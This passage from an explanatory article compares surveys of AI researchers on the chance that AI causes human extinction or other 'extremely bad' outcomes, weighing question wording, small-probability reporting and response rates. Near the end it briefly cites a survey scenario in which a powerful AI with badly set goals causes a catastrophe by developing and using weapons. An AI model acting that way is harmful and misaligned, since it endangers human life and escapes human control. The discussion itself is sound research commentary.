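5% × 25% ≈ 1.3% and 5% × 18% ≈ 0.9%,

or a chance of literal extinction of around 1%. This is the best available guess at what the objection would do to the headline figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

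The main difficulty is that "at least 10% of humanity dies" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" cover different outcomes. If AI helped start a war that killed a billion people, but the survivors rebuilt and flourished, that would be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition. An ESPAI respondent judging the "overall" impact "in the long run" might well not call it extremely bad. If most respondents left such disasters out, extinction would make up more than a quarter of the category. But a permanent worldwide dictatorship that killed few people would not be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, and many people would call it extremely bad. Including such outcomes would make extinction's share smaller.

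The tournament's experts were also unusual in that about 42% said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. That probably raised their 3%. It may also have raised extinction's share of the total, since people who have read a lot about extinction may find it easier to imagine than other researchers do. ESPAI's respondents are much less specialised. Grace reports in the AI Impacts FAQ that only 10.3% of them described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and that those who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else.

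Comparing ESPAI's 5% with the tournament's 3% can't tell us what share of the 5% is extinction. The two numbers come from different people, and ESPAI's respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and had no deadline. ESPAI's hundred-year question is a closer match in time and also has a median of 5%, but it includes disempowerment as well as extinction. Subtracting 3% from that 5% wouldn't isolate the risk of disempowerment, because the two figures still come from different groups of people.

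### Can people report a probability as small as 1%?

If the typical researcher's figure for literal extinction is around 1%, it may be too small for an ordinary survey to measure well. When Karger and colleagues showed college graduates examples of rare events, their estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of exactly six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

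Grace replies that someone with a tiny estimate would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also argues that if people who answered 5% really believed the risk was below 1%, the many answers of 10% or 50% would be hard to interpret. Either those were also confused attempts to enter tiny numbers, or many people's true estimates were above 10% and strangely few were around 5%. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable than the higher ones.

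Her last argument compares respondents by how much they have thought about AI risk. People who think about it for long enough will probably come across other rare events to compare it with. If such comparisons made people cut their estimates drastically, ESPAI respondents who had thought about the subject a lot should give lower numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

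Together these points make it unlikely that the 5% is inflated a millionfold. They don't rule out a smaller effect, such as people answering 5% when careful thought would have led them to 2%. The superforecasters, who had a lot of practice with small probabilities, gave a median of 0.38%, or about one in 260. That is far below ESPAI's 5% but tens of thousands of times higher than one in 20 million.

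Grace concedes that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. As she says, this makes no difference to the 5% median for an "extremely bad outcome". But it could matter if the median for literal extinction were about 1%, because that median would fall among those answers. If AI Impacts ever asks about literal extinction alone, the result could therefore depend as much on whether people can enter decimals or odds as on the wording.

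### The same label, with a median of 2%

Baobao Zhang and colleagues used the "extremely bad" wording in a survey between the first two ESPAI waves. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) replied. They recruited people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, and recontacted people from the 2016 ESPAI sample. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they reported a median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome.

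Here too, the probability of extinction can't exceed the probability of an extremely bad outcome, so the median respondent's probability of extinction was at most 2%. That upper bound is lower than ESPAI's, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask respondents how much of the 2% they assigned to extinction.

It also isn't clear why their median was lower. Some respondents may have thought the AI they were asked about was less dangerous than HLMI, because it only had to do at least 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas HLMI has to be better at every task. The median can also jump when only a few people change their answers, because most people pick round numbers such as 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. ESPAI surveyed researchers from the same two conferences three years earlier and three years later and found a median of 5% both times, so there is little reason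 to see the 2% as a trend.

The comparison suggests that the headline figure is less settled than three identical ESPAI medians make it look. If the typical answer for the whole category could be 2% in one survey and 5% in another, any estimate of the extinction part is uncertain too. For example, if extinction accounts for a quarter of the category, its probability would be 0.5% using the first survey and 1.25% using the second.

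### "As bad as an all-out nuclear war"

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They found that 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

Improve the News summarised this result as "Survey: 36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe", but the respondents had agreed only that such a catastrophe was plausible. A researcher who gives it a 1% chance could agree, as could one who gives it 30%, while someone who reserves "plausible" for likelier events might disagree at 5%. The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, and it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

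The threshold doesn't isolate extinction either, because an all-out nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave many alive. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison. This is modest evidence that researchers think about large disasters short of extinction, as the objection to the 5% figure assumes. But these respondents were answering a question about nuclear war, and a question whose only example is extinction may bring different outcomes to mind.

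### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Of the 3,718 people who answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 3.4% (about 126) named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

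In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, took this as a sign that researchers mostly aren't concerned. The result shows that extinction isn't what most researchers bring up first, but not how likely they think it is.

A researcher's top worry is not enough to infer the probability they give extinction, because it also depends on how bad an outcome would be, how soon it might come and what the person happens to be thinking about that day. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that AI will make misinformation much worse and gives extinction a 5% chance. Asked for one worry, they may well name misinformation, because it is nearly certain and already happening. If every researcher thought this way, nobody in the London survey would name existential risk, and the ESPAI median would still be 5%. Another researcher might give extinction only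 a 0.5% chance and name it anyway, because nothing else would be as bad.

The existential risk category also covered more than extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues describe it as the fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". They counted worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want, separately (4.0%), and did the same with disempowerment (1.0%). One researcher sorted the answers by hand and could give each up to three labels, so the three categories may overlap and together cover at most 8.4% of respondents. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because these related worries were counted separately.

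Doubts about whether very advanced AI is coming also lower the number. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. ESPAI's five-outcome question removes that doubt by telling respondents to assume HLMI will exist.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI, arguing that asking experts for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' views are, and doesn't let people describe risk in other ways. Their open question about worries does let people do that, but it doesn't produce the probabilities needed to judge whether 5% overstates the chance of extinction.

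### The London survey's response rate

AI Impacts has criticised the London survey in turn. In the FAQ, Grace puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for ESPAI in 2023. She also says the team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, didn't seem to report any effort to reduce or measure bias in who replied, and wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. The difference comes from what each side counts:

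| Stage of the London survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Grace's 4% is in the last row. ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the final question, so it is probably fairest to compare 5.3% with 14%. ESPAI's response rate is still much higher, partly because it paid people and the London team did not. The 2026 paper answers part of the complaint about transparency by explaining that the team chose people at random from researchers who had written AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024.

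A low response rate makes bias more likely, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell us the direction of the bias. People who worry about extinction might have been keener to reply, but so might people annoyed by talk of it. Even if everyone had replied, the team would have had a list of worries without probabilities.

### ESPAI's own ranking of concerns

ESPAI has its own evidence on worries, from the 2023 question about eleven scenarios. These are the five that the largest shares thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, according to Grace and colleagues:

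| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

ESPAI's order is much like the London survey's, with the misuse of AI and false information near the top of both lists, but the percentages are very different. Only 8.8% of the London respondents named misinformation, while 86% of ESPAI's thought it deserved at least substantial concern. The surveys reached different people about nine months apart, but that can hardly explain a tenfold gap. Most of it must come from the London survey asking for one worry while ESPAI asked people to rate each scenario. Many more people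 than the 3.4% who named existential risk could therefore easily be concerned about it. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, at least a third of respondents thought even the least worrying scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

None of the eleven scenarios is extinction. In the closest one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons, which could leave some survivors or none. More familiar worries could also end in extinction. Someone who rates engineered viruses as an extreme concern may be thinking of an outbreak that kills thousands of people or one that kills everybody. The London answers are similarly unclear, since Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific example. Some respondents whom the team filed under "malicious use" may therefore have been worried about extinction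 caused by people rather than by a rogue machine.
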